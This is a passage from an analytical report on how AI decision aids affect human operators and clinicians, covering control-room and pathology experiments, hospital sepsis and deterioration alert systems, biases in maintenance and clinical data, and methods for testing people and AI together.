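Most participants failed scenario 3, and the AI made no clear difference. Participants with AI kept the temperature under control for a slightly shorter time than those without it, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Only prioritising the alarms reduced the failure rate, with group 2 failing less often than group 1 (p = 0.03).

Two statistical models of the same data give different pictures of the chance of success in this scenario.

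| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (with AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The AI group comes third in one model and first in the other. The logistic regression treats the group number as a quantity with a single coefficient, which assumes that each step from group 1 to group 4 changes the odds in the same direction. A steady rise is therefore partly built into its estimates. The Bayesian network does not make this assumption, but each of its figures is based on only about 20 people. Neither model is good evidence that the AI helped or harmed participants in scenario 3.

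The AI may have had less to offer in the third scenario. Its developers modelled the tank system in detail for the first two scenarios but considered a model of the whole process infeasible for the third, so they built a smaller one for that fault. Participants also struggled to concentrate. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that a supervisor told participants to attend only to the reactor alarm, and none of them did.

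The AI advice gave participants more to read. Several did not notice a suggestion at first, and some skipped crucial steps in it. Many preferred the on-screen procedures. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted, became confused and stopped using the AI. Adding advice to a crowded screen without removing anything may slow the operator's response.

Reaction time also did not help either statistical model predict who would fail. The number of alarms and the scenario were the best predictors, although a high number of alarms can result from a failing response as well as cause one.

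These results come from people with an hour of training, facing faults the developers had built the AI to handle. No scenario included deliberately wrong advice, so the experiment shows how much an AI speeds people up when it is mostly right. It does not measure how many would have followed wrong advice.

### Faster participants who knew less about the plant

Participants with AI were less able to answer questions about the plant while running it. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared 25 people who had the AI with 23 who did not. At three points in every scenario, the researchers asked each participant what was happening, what they planned to do and what would follow. The AI group scored significantly lower overall, and lower on monitoring and intervention in particular.

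Participants also rated their own situation awareness after each scenario, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. The questions asked during the task are better evidence, because people may not realise what they have missed. The AI group reported less frustration, but its overall workload score was not significantly lower. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports a reduction in cognitive workload.

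Eye tracking suggests a reason for the lower awareness. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) reports that, while critical alarms were active, participants with AI looked at its suggestions more than at the procedures. They also opened fewer of the detailed plant diagrams. This saves time when the advice is right, but leaves participants knowing less about the plant when the advice is wrong or stops. However, participants who accepted more of the AI's suggestions tended to have higher awareness than others in the AI group, so following advice does not necessarily mean understanding the plant less.

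The same paper found nearly equal outcomes in the two groups and better overall performance without AI, which conflicts with *Managing the unexpected*. The reason is unclear. The earlier paper defines overall performance in one place by recovery time and in another by how correctly participants stabilised the plant. It also averages the three scenarios, so a poor result in one can obscure gains in the other two.

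### Pathologists with ten seconds

In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images and no time limit for the other half.

| Average error, in percentage points | Without AI | With AI |
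|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten-second limit | 15.3 | 12.2 |

The AI improved the estimates overall, and specialists who had ten seconds and the AI were on average more accurate than unhurried specialists without it. This supports the case for AI where time is short. But everyone saw the same images first alone and then with the AI, so practice could account for part of the gain.

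The AI also introduced new errors. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements, a wrong AI estimate led a specialist to the wrong side of a clinical threshold, which is the automation-bias rate of about 7 percent mentioned earlier. Nineteen of these cases occurred with the time limit and 19 without it, but the counts are too small to rule out a difference of about 4 percentage points in either direction.

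These errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points against 19.4 without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but each average comes from only 19 cases, and the errors vary widely within both sets. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the 8-point difference is uncertain by about 12 points either way. The researchers limited this part of their analysis to descriptive statistics. The finding justifies a larger experiment but is too weak to establish the effect.

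### Whether hurried people rely more on AI

The evidence that time pressure increased the specialists' reliance on the AI is stronger, because it uses nearly all the judgements. Researchers can describe a final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI estimate

The weight w is 0 for a specialist who ignores the AI and 1 for one who copies it. The average weight was 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017).

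This change is modest. Suppose a specialist correctly estimates 20 percent and the AI estimates 60 percent. The final estimate would be 39.2 percent at the lower weight and 41.6 percent at the higher one, so time pressure would add only 2.4 points to the error. The average increase in reliance is therefore too small to explain the 8-point difference in the severe errors. A few specialists may have copied the AI almost completely under time pressure, or the difference may be due to chance.

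More experienced specialists gave the AI less weight. Specialists felt more confident with the AI than without it, and those who felt most confident during the assisted round relied on it more. Confidence was a less reliable protection against AI errors than experience, since operators may feel confident because the AI's output matches their own judgment, even when it is wrong.

Other experiments have found conflicting effects of time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues in which people relied more on automation when time was short, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which they relied on it less. When Rastogi and colleagues asked people to predict students' performance with AI help, those with little time were worse at moving away from the AI's prediction. Participants who knew the subject found this easier.

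The conflict may depend on whether using the advice takes longer than doing without it. A number beside a tissue image takes a second to read, so a hurried person can rely on it. If operators must read several steps of advice and compare them with the plant, the advice could be the first thing they drop when short of time. In the simulated control room, some participants turned to the AI only when they realised that they had no time to work through the full procedure. Operators may therefore use a system differently in an emergency than on a quiet shift.

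The experimental time limit also differs from time pressure at work. Pathologists usually hurry because many cases are waiting, not because a countdown is running. An operator in an emergency does face a real deadline, but must also deal with fear, noise and other people's questions.

### A hospital trial with fewer deaths

Some of the best evidence from live use comes from CONCERN, an early warning system that estimates the risk that a hospital patient is deteriorating. It uses patterns in nurses' records, such as how often they measure vital signs and add comments. Worried nurses tend to check more often, so the records can reflect their concern before the vital signs look alarming.

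In a year-long trial, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two US health systems to use the CONCERN system or continue usual care (*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, *Nature Medicine*, 2025). The trial covered more than 60,000 hospital stays. Patients in the CONCERN units had about a 36 percent lower risk of death at any given time in hospital, and their risk of sepsis was about 7 percent lower. Their stays were about a tenth shorter, and unplanned transfers to intensive care were about 25 percent more frequent.

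More transfers alongside fewer deaths suggest that staff recognised deterioration earlier and moved patients while treatment could still help, though more transfers alone would usually look like a bad result. This is an inference, because the main outcomes do not include the time from a warning to the staff's response. The trial tested the score and the care team's decisions together, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from an earlier warning and how much from a better decision. Staff also knew whether they had the system, which may have led some to watch their patients more closely.

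The warning may not have been early for the nurses. If the score rises because a nurse already suspects trouble, the AI's contribution may be to get that suspicion to a doctor sooner. This is valuable, but it depends on nurses continuing to check and record as they did before. If they came to rely on the score and made fewer extra checks, the data behind it would become weaker.

The trial is much stronger evidence than a simulation because it measured deaths among real patients. It is less informative about the invented reactor. A patient may deteriorate over many hours, which gives staff time to visit the bedside, repeat a test and consult a colleague, while the reactor's operator has 300 seconds between the alert and the latest decision time. The result is also specific to CONCERN and the hospitals that used it. Another hospital warning system, the Epic Sepsis Model, missed most sepsis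 cases.

### What would verify Honeywell's predicted alarms

Honeywell claims that its control-room assistant predicted alarms 5 to 10 minutes ahead. This claim is only about earlier warning, and it means little without a count of false predictions.

The invented reactor shows how easy it is to get an earlier warning without AI. Suppose its ordinary alarm goes off when the pressure reaches 82. If the pressure falls from 100 by 3 points a minute, that takes six minutes. An engineer who moves the alarm limit to 97 gets a warning after one minute, five minutes earlier. But if the readings scatter around 100 with a standard deviation of 1, random variation alone will take about 12 readings a day below 97, causing more than 4,000 false alarms a year.

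To test the claim, an independent evaluator would run the assistant at several plants and record its predictions without showing them to operators. The evaluator would count the alarms it predicted, the alarms it missed and its false predictions, and publish the spread of lead times as well as the average. The evaluator would also compare the assistant with a simple method, such as extending the recent trend in a straight line, adjusted to produce the same number of false predictions. If the simple method warned just as early, the AI would offer no advantage in warning time.

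The silent period matters because operators who see a correct prediction can prevent the alarm that would have confirmed it. The record then shows a prediction with no alarm after it, just as it would for a false prediction. Once the predictions are live, the evaluator needs a different test. The plant could show them during randomly chosen shifts and hide them during others, then compare the number of alarms, the time operators took to act, and the number of unnecessary interventions. Comparing lost production and equipment damage would show whether acting earlier was worthwhile.

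### Why a gain in one can cost another

An earlier warning usually rests on less evidence. In scenario 2 of the control-room experiment, the AI first diagnosed a failed control valve. Ten seconds later, when new readings still did not fit that diagnosis, the AI correctly identified the nitrogen supply as the cause. An operator who acted on the first diagnosis would have responded ten seconds sooner but treated the wrong fault.

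Operators may respond faster because the display is better or because they skip checking the AI's output, and response times alone cannot distinguish the two. The Ohio State nursing study showed how much performance can fall when a prediction is misleading, yet an operator who follows such a prediction immediately will have an excellent response time.

Worse decisions can still produce better outcomes when time is very short. Suppose 100 pumps fail at reactors like the invented one. Without AI, operators choose the right action in 90 cases but are too late in 20 of them, so they prevent harm in 70. With AI, they check less and choose the right action in only 80 cases, but they are always in time, so they prevent harm in all 80, ten more than without AI. If the pumps instead fail slowly enough to leave an hour, operators without AI prevent harm in 90 cases, and those with AI still prevent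 it in 80, ten fewer.

A plant can also use the time AI saves to protect the quality of the decision. If better advice cut the reactor operator's diagnosis from 150 seconds to 60, the operator could use the 90 seconds saved to check the raw readings, which there was no time to do before, and the time margin would stay the same. The procedure would have to require that check, since an operator who sees an alert with an answer beside it has a strong reason to act at once.

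## Why data from systems in service can mislead a safety analysis

Engineers have weeks to analyse in-service data, but that time is of little use if the plant never recorded the failures they need to know about. A plant's records depend on who reports faults, how hard the equipment works, when technicians replace parts and which sensors keep working. An AI trained on those records learns the effects of these factors along with the behaviour of the pumps.

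Aviation has the same difficulty, although it collects enormous amounts of data. The Flight Safety Foundation's July 2026 forum report lists four problems with the data behind AI safety tools and suggests safeguards for each.

| Problem | How it can mislead | Suggested safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmented data | Separate systems with different definitions give an unreliable picture and false confidence | Common definitions, and systems that can exchange data |
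| Incomplete or unrepresentative data | The data do not match the operation the analyst is judging | Show users the gaps before they draw conclusions |
| Faults in the data pipeline | Data arrive late, corrupted or inconsistent between sources | Check data automatically, and keep a record of where each value came from |
| Bias in the sources | Reporting habits, exposure and past decisions shape the data | Compare operations only after checking these differences, with expert help |

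The Foundation calls this a discussion paper and does not present its points as recommendations or as the agreed position of the participants. The paper contains no worked cases or measurements, so it shows which problems practitioners recognise but not how common or serious they are. Examples from engineering and medicine better show how large the errors can be.

### Few failures

A machine that rarely fails provides little evidence about its failure rate. Suppose a new type of pump has run for 3,000 hours without a failure. Dividing failures by hours gives a failure rate of zero, which is not credible. A more useful calculation is how high the rate could be before 3,000 hours without a failure would be surprising.

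If failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

Setting this probability to 5 percent gives λT = ln(20), which is 2.996, or almost exactly 3. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore

λ = 3/T

If a pump runs for 3,000 hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1 per 1,000 hours. A pump with that failure rate would fail almost nine times in a year of continuous running, yet one in 20 such pumps would get through the first 3,000 hours without a failure.

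Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is more than 30, they can use 3/n as the upper bound on its risk. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death could still have a death rate of 5 percent.

Low failure rates take a very long time to demonstrate in this way. To show that a pump fails less than once in 100,000 hours, a company would need 300,000 hours without a failure, equivalent to 34 pumps running for a year. To show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, the company would need about 340,000 pumps running for a year. Engineers therefore have to support these claims with other evidence, such as physical tests and the records of similar designs.

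The bound is only an upper limit on the failure rate, and the true rate may be far lower. An engineer who ranked pumps by their upper bounds would put the new pump, which has had no failures, behind an old model known to fail once in 3,000 hours, only because the new pump has run for so little time.

The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant and that someone would have recorded any failure. Thirty pumps that each ran for 100 hours provide 3,000 hours of data, but that data can't show wear that begins after a pump has run for 1,000 hours. A year of gentle operation is also poor evidence of how a pump will perform at full load.

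The scarcity of failures also limits tests of the AI. If the AI detected all 40 pump failures in a test, its supplier could accurately report that it had never missed a failure, but its true miss rate could still be about 7 percent.

### Uneven reporting and unequal exposure

A plant that reports most of its faults can look more dangerous than a plant that has more faults but reports fewer of them. For example, two plants might have the same number of pumps. The first has 40 faults in a year, and its staff report 80 percent of them, or 32. The second has 60 faults, but its staff report only 30 percent, or 18. An AI that learned from the reports would rate the second plant as safer. If the company rewarded plants for having few reported faults, it would also encourage staff to report less.

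Ten years of reports from the same plants would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. To correct this error, the company needs data that do not depend on people's willingness to report, such as sensor records or an independent inspection of some pumps at both plants.

Failure counts can also mislead when equipment has had unequal chances to fail. A main pump that fails four times in 8,000 hours has more failures than a standby pump that fails once in 400 hours, but its rate per hour is only a fifth as high. A single failure is weak evidence of the standby pump's rate, and if standby pumps mostly fail when they start, failures per start may be a better measure than failures per hour. By that measure, the main pump could again look less reliable.

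Exposure also differs between hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) examined the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The median patient received 93 scores at the University of Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. A patient without sepsis who receives 93 scores has many more chances to trigger a false alarm than one who receives 11. A difference between the two hospitals in false alarms per patient would therefore partly reflect how long their patients stay.

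### Parts replaced before they fail

Good maintenance prevents failures that would otherwise appear in the record. If technicians replace every pump seal at 10,000 hours, the plant has no data on older seals. An AI can still produce a risk score for a seal at 15,000 hours, but only by extrapolating from newer seals. The plant would need data on older seals to decide whether it could replace them less often.

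The distortion is worse when technicians choose which parts to replace based on their condition. Suppose 50 pumps in a large fleet vibrate strongly, and 45 of them would fail within a year without replacement. Technicians replace all 50 before any fail. The record then contains no failures among the strongly vibrating pumps, while 2 percent of the quiet pumps failed. An AI trained on this record would predict that strongly vibrating pumps are less likely to fail than quiet ones. If managers used its predictions to decide which pumps to replace, technicians would leave the vibrating ones in service.

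When technicians replace parts based only on age, engineers normally record each replaced part as "still working at 10,000 hours" instead of as a part that never fails, and use statistical methods that accept such incomplete lifetimes. These methods give wrong answers when technicians remove parts because they look worn, since those parts would probably have failed sooner than the ones left in place. The plant then has to record why each part was removed, and can also dismantle some of the removed parts to see how close they were to failing.

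### Readings that are missing when conditions are worst

Severe conditions can disable the sensors that would record them. In 2009, ice formed on the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disengaged. The crew then did not fly the manual recovery that the situation required. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) describes the accident as an example of skills that become fragile when automation stops working as expected, and warns against reducing it to automation bias. The accident also matters for data analysis, because deleting all periods without a valid airspeed from flight data would remove the worst icing and keep the mild cases.

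A record can be 99 percent complete and still omit an entire failure. The invented reactor's sensor takes 8,640 readings a day, so a day with 99 percent of its readings can lack 86 of them. If these are consecutive, the gap lasts more than 14 minutes, longer than the reactor's whole time budget. Analysts should therefore check what the plant was doing when data went missing, as well as how much is missing.

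The Epic Sepsis Model has a similar gap at the start of a hospital stay. Its developer advises against using the second version's scores in the first hour for patients without a blood count, because the scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases at the four health systems studied, and some were already very ill when they arrived.

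At the University of Michigan, the exclusion removed 30 percent of sepsis cases, and the researchers chose an alert threshold that caught 60 percent of the rest. Counting the excluded patients as misses would lower the share to about 42 percent. Both figures are legitimate, because a warning has little value for a patient who is obviously septic on arrival. But a hospital manager would be wrong to expect the software to catch 60 percent of all sepsis cases.

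Data can also be complete but out of date, as when a military target record describes what a building was used for years earlier.

### Correct warnings that look wrong

When a warning leads someone to prevent a failure, the record looks like a false alarm, as with Honeywell's predicted alarms. Suppose an AI gives alerts on 100 pumps, 60 of which would fail without attention, and misses another 20 that do fail. Technicians overhaul the 100 pumps and prevent 50 of the 60 failures.

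| | If nobody acted | After the overhauls |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed by a failure | 60 | 10 |
| Alerts not followed by a failure | 40 | 90 |
| Failures without an alert | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent precision | 60% | 10% |
| Apparent recall | 75% | 33% |

The AI performs equally well in both columns, but in the second it appears to be wrong nine times out of ten. Its apparent accuracy falls as the technicians respond better. A manager who saw only the second column might switch off a system that had just prevented 50 failures.

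*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026, preprint) measured this effect in simulated patients. The AI's true accuracy never changed, but when its alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed recall was off by about 40 percent of its true value and the observed precision by about 65 percent. The size of the error in a real hospital would depend on how often staff act on alerts and how well the treatment works.

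An evaluator who knows how many failures the alerts prevented can correct the precision:

true precision = observed precision + (failures prevented ÷ alerts)

In the pump example, this gives 10 percent + 50/100 = 60 percent. Nobody observes the 50 prevented failures, so the number has to be estimated. Ansari and colleagues estimate prevented events from the effect of the treatment and from how much more often patients receive it once the AI is in use. Their method requires data on everything that influences both who gets treated and who falls ill, and no test can confirm that the data are sufficient. It also works only for yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, and only if staff learn of the prediction through alerts.

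Hiding the AI's output at random, as suggested earlier for Honeywell's assistant, would remove the need for the estimate. But once hospital staff rely on a system, withholding its output may put patients at risk. Tracking whether patient outcomes improve is easier, but outcomes also change with the seasons and other treatments, and a good model will not improve them if staff ignore it.

Developers who retrain a model on the altered outcomes can make it worse, because the new version learns that the states it used to flag are harmless. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a remedy in which the model predicts what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment. For pumps, the equivalent is to make two separate predictions of failure, one if the plant does nothing and one after an overhaul.

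Engineers, unlike doctors, can also dismantle a pump during an overhaul to see whether it was about to fail. If they find a worn bearing, the plant can count the warning as correct even though the pump never broke down.

### Pumps that nobody inspected

Dismantling only the pumps with alerts reveals the false alarms, but not the degraded pumps for which the AI gave no alert.

Consider a company with 1,000 pumps, of which 100 are degraded. The AI flags 150 pumps, and 70 of these are degraded.

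| | Degraded | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 820 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If technicians inspect only the 150 pumps that the AI flagged, they find 70 of the 100 degraded pumps but not the 30 that the AI missed. Because the company doesn't know about those 30, the AI seems to have missed nothing. The inspections do give the correct precision, 70 out of 150 or 47 percent, which may persuade managers that they have tested the AI properly.

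The company can estimate the number of misses by also inspecting a random tenth of the 850 unflagged pumps. On average, three of these 85 pumps will be degraded. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 30 missed pumps, or a miss rate of 30 percent. The company inspects 235 pumps in total instead of 1,000.

One sample gives only a rough answer. It will usually contain one to six degraded pumps, which corresponds to 10 to 60 missed pumps and a miss rate of about 12 to 46 percent. In about one sample in 25, technicians will find no degraded pumps. By the rule of three, finding none among 85 pumps gives an upper bound of 3/85, or 3.5 percent, which is 30 of the 850 pumps, so even this result would not rule out the true number of misses. The company can narrow the range by combining samples from later inspections with the first, if the pumps and the AI stay much the same.

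The selection has to be random. If technicians choose the pumps that are easiest to reach, the sample may leave out pumps in hot or cramped places, which could be the ones that wear fastest. Engineers who expect most misses among pumps that score just below the threshold can inspect more of those pumps, but they must then weight each result to account for the pump's chance of selection.

Skipping the random sample also affects future versions of the AI. If the company retrains it on inspected pumps alone, a type of damage the AI does not recognise will enter the training data only when a pump breaks down. The same problem can arise with the tools that screen ultrasonic recordings of reactor parts.

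### The Epic Sepsis Model

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model performed much worse in an independent test than its developer, the US electronic medical records supplier Epic Systems, had reported. Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. It released the model in 2018.

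*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) is the study mentioned earlier, in which Epic's model missed two thirds of sepsis cases. It tested the model on the records of Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. It also measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. A perfect model has an AUC of 100 percent, and a coin toss has 50 percent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent, but the study found 63 percent.

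Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis and its onset. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. They had also set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way is trained to predict the cases that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise them. The independent researchers used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, considered Epic's definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

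The clinical benefit was also small. The model gave alerts in 18 percent of hospital stays, but only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (7 percent) both had an alert and had not received antibiotics in time. For most of the others, the model gave no alert or the clinicians had already acted.

A later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital system showed how strongly the result depends on the time of the prediction. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives these figures for the AUC:

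| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Only those before anyone ordered a blood culture | 53% |

The model was hardly better than chance before doctors ordered a blood culture, which they do when they suspect a serious infection. The researchers suspect that it was detecting the doctors' concern from the tests and treatments in the record. A model that predicts pump failures could make the same error if its inputs included orders for extra vibration tests. It would predict failures well in stored data, but mostly after a technician had become worried.

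Using the staff's suspicion is not always a fault, since the successful CONCERN system does so deliberately. But passing a nurse's concern to a doctor is a different purpose from detecting sepsis before anyone notices it, and each system has to be tested for the purpose it is meant to serve.

Results for the first version also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 47 to 83 percent in independent tests. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Data from three health systems were unrepresentative of many others, and so a poor guide to them.

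Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. By August 2025, according to the company, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

The second version is clearly better. In a 2026 study of about 227,000 patient encounters at four health systems, Wong and colleagues found that it had AUCs of 82 to 92 percent, compared with 65 to 84 percent for the first version on the same patients. Epic reported 83 to 86 percent for the new version, so this time the independent results broadly agreed with the developer's. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUC fell slightly, to between 80 and 90 percent.

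At thresholds that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of patients with an alert had sepsis. Staff who responded to every alert would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected, or receive far more alerts.

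The new study has its own bias. It counts patients as septic only if they had signs of organ failure and a suspected infection, which the researchers identified from a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody treated are therefore not counted as cases, so missing them does not lower the model's score. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that then classify the patient as septic, which makes a doubtful alert look correct. The opposite error occurs when a successful intervention makes a correct alert look wrong. An evaluator cannot assume that these errors cancel out.

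Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the new version came into use, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. Both facts make a large distortion less likely. The study did not measure whether the new version saves lives.

### Analysts who start from the AI's findings

Engineers increasingly use AI to search the records, which can help with some of the problems above. The Flight Safety Foundation points out that AI lets analysts examine everyday operations, whereas they previously had time only for failures and breaches of limits. It may also find weak signals too scattered for a person to notice. However, an analyst who reads the AI's summary instead of the reports can miss whatever the AI overlooks.

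Suppose an AI sorts 5,000 maintenance reports on pumps into seal wear, bearing damage and motor faults. In twelve reports from different plants, pumps lost pressure after a software update, and the AI files these under motor faults. The analyst checks a few reports in each category, finds the sorting reasonable and writes a safety case with three hazards. All three are well supported, so a colleague who reviews the safety case has no reason to ask about a fourth. If a plant under-reports faults, some of its pressure losses will also be missing from the 5,000 reports.

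Stein argues that when the AI flags nothing, reviewers in this position may take that as evidence that no problem exists. Once the AI has described the likely issue, they may search less widely for other explanations. Like operators, they can check less and lose skill after months or years of mostly correct outputs. Adding reviewers may not help, since each can assume that another has checked. In experiments Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had not flagged.

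Nuclear regulators have protections that a control room lacks, since they can take months over a document, pass it through several levels of review and require written reasons. These protections weaken if the reasons merely repeat the AI's output. Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear reviews is limited because few regulators use AI in this way yet, and offers the argument as a warning.

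The closest measurements come from medicine. Stein describes a study of clinicians in 13 US states in which accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while advice from a systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI also explained its advice, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower, and the difference between the two losses was not statistically significant. Biased service data can produce a systematically biased AI, so the result is relevant to safety analysts, although they have more time and different training than clinicians.

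Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, uses a mathematical model to compare ways of dividing the work. An analyst working alone finds 85 percent of the safety issues in a system, and an AI finds 65 percent. In the most common arrangement, the AI writes a first draft and the analyst reviews it. The analyst then finds an issue the AI missed with a probability of only

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.086

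The first factor is based on the assumption that the draft narrows the range of hazards the analyst considers, and the second on the assumption that checking the draft leaves 30 percent of the effort for looking beyond it. The third is the share of their own findings that analysts keep when the AI does not list them. The fourth is based on the assumption that managers cut the time for the analysis by 40 percent, and the last is the analyst's normal ability. Together, the AI and the analyst find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086, or 68 percent of the issues, which is fewer than the analyst would find alone.

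| Way of working | Issues found in the model |
|---|---|
| One analyst without AI | 85% |
| AI writes a draft, one analyst reviews it | 68% |
| Three analysts and the AI work separately, then combine their findings | 88% |
| Analyst does the safety reasoning, AI does formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| Analyst finishes a first analysis, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique chose these numbers as plausible illustrations, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The result depends heavily on them. If the draft did not affect the analyst and the time stayed the same, the first arrangement with AI would find 95 percent of the issues, more than any other arrangement.

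The comparison is also uneven, because one arrangement has three analysts. With three reviewers, the draft-first arrangement would reach 73 percent by the same formula, still well below 88 percent. The 90 percent figure for working first and using the AI afterwards assumes the analyst has as much time as before. If a shorter schedule reduced the analyst's own share from 85 to 72 percent, the total would fall to about 81 percent, less than the 85 percent one unhurried analyst finds without AI.

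The model is useful for deciding what a company should measure. For a system with known hazards, the company could give one group of engineers an AI draft and another group only the raw records, then count the hazards each group finds. Siddique cites a related experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Safety analysis may include many such tasks. In another study Siddique cites, four leading language models each listed process hazards, and only 19 to 37 percent of the scenarios were valid.

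Some precautions take little effort and can begin before such measurements exist. The Flight Safety Foundation suggests keeping the original reports beside the AI's summaries and classifications, which would let an analyst find the 12 misfiled reports. It also suggests running a new AI alongside the established method at first and comparing the results. Before opening the AI's summary of the pump reports, an analyst could read a random sample of the originals and list the hazards they mention. A sample of 250 would have about a 46 percent chance of including at least one of the 12 reports. Searching all 5,000 for words such as "update" would be more reliable, but an analyst would need to suspect the software already to choose those words.

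## Testing operators and AI together, before and during service

Better records would make tests of an AI more accurate, but most such tests leave out the operator. Engineers run the AI on stored cases and count its errors, which shows how good the outputs are but not what people do with them. Few AI medical devices have had any further test. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined 1,357 that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised. According to HealthDay (2026), only 2.5 percent were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated only three devices for clinical effectiveness.

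### What an average hides

Suppose a company tests the invented reactor's AI on 1,000 simulated faults. Operators judge the faults first without the AI and then, months later, with it. All the figures are hypothetical.

| AI output | Cases | Correct decisions without AI | Correct decisions with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 720 | 873 |
| Middling | 80 | 56 | 60 |
| Badly wrong | 20 | 17 | 9 |
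| All cases | 1,000 | 793 | 942 |

With the AI, the share of correct decisions rises from 79 to 94 percent, but in the 20 cases where the AI is badly wrong, operators' correct decisions fall from 17 to 9. If those 20 cases are failing pumps and most of the other faults are minor, the AI may have made the reactor more dangerous despite the better overall result.

With the AI on the screen, operators miss 11 of its serious errors in the 20 cases. Separate tests of the AI and the operators would not reveal this. Operators alone get 17 of the cases right, so an engineer might expect them to miss only three of the errors.

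The Ohio State nursing researchers have seen the same pattern in several fields. They write in AI Frontiers that every AI tool they tested had performed impressively by itself, which put organisations under pressure to deploy it, but that every test with people then revealed significant weaknesses. They also criticise the US government's AI Risk Management Framework and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Both call for human oversight, but neither addresses how the AI changes the judgement of the person overseeing it.

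### Joint Activity Testing

The researchers' own method, Joint Activity Testing, measures how well people and AI perform together as cases get harder. A company could apply it to the reactor in five steps:

1. Engineers choose a measure of performance, such as the share of correct decisions or the time taken, and a measure of challenge, such as how fast the pressure falls.
2. They collect cases with known answers, run the AI on them, and sort them by whether its output is strong, mediocre or poor.
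3. Operators judge the cases, some with the AI and some without it.
4. Engineers plot performance against challenge, with and without the AI, and report the strong, mediocre and poor cases separately.
5. They look for points at which performance collapses, and for cases in which operators do worse with the AI than without it.

The choice of cases largely determines what the test can find. If the AI fails only on cases that operators also find very hard, they will do poorly even without it, so the test will show little harm from its errors. The test therefore needs some cases that operators find easy and the AI gets wrong, such as a steep fall in pressure that the AI attributes to a valve adjustment.

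A plant should test a cross-section of its crews instead of assuming that its senior operators are safe. According to the AI Frontiers article, neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, although more experienced specialists in the pathology experiment did give the AI less weight.

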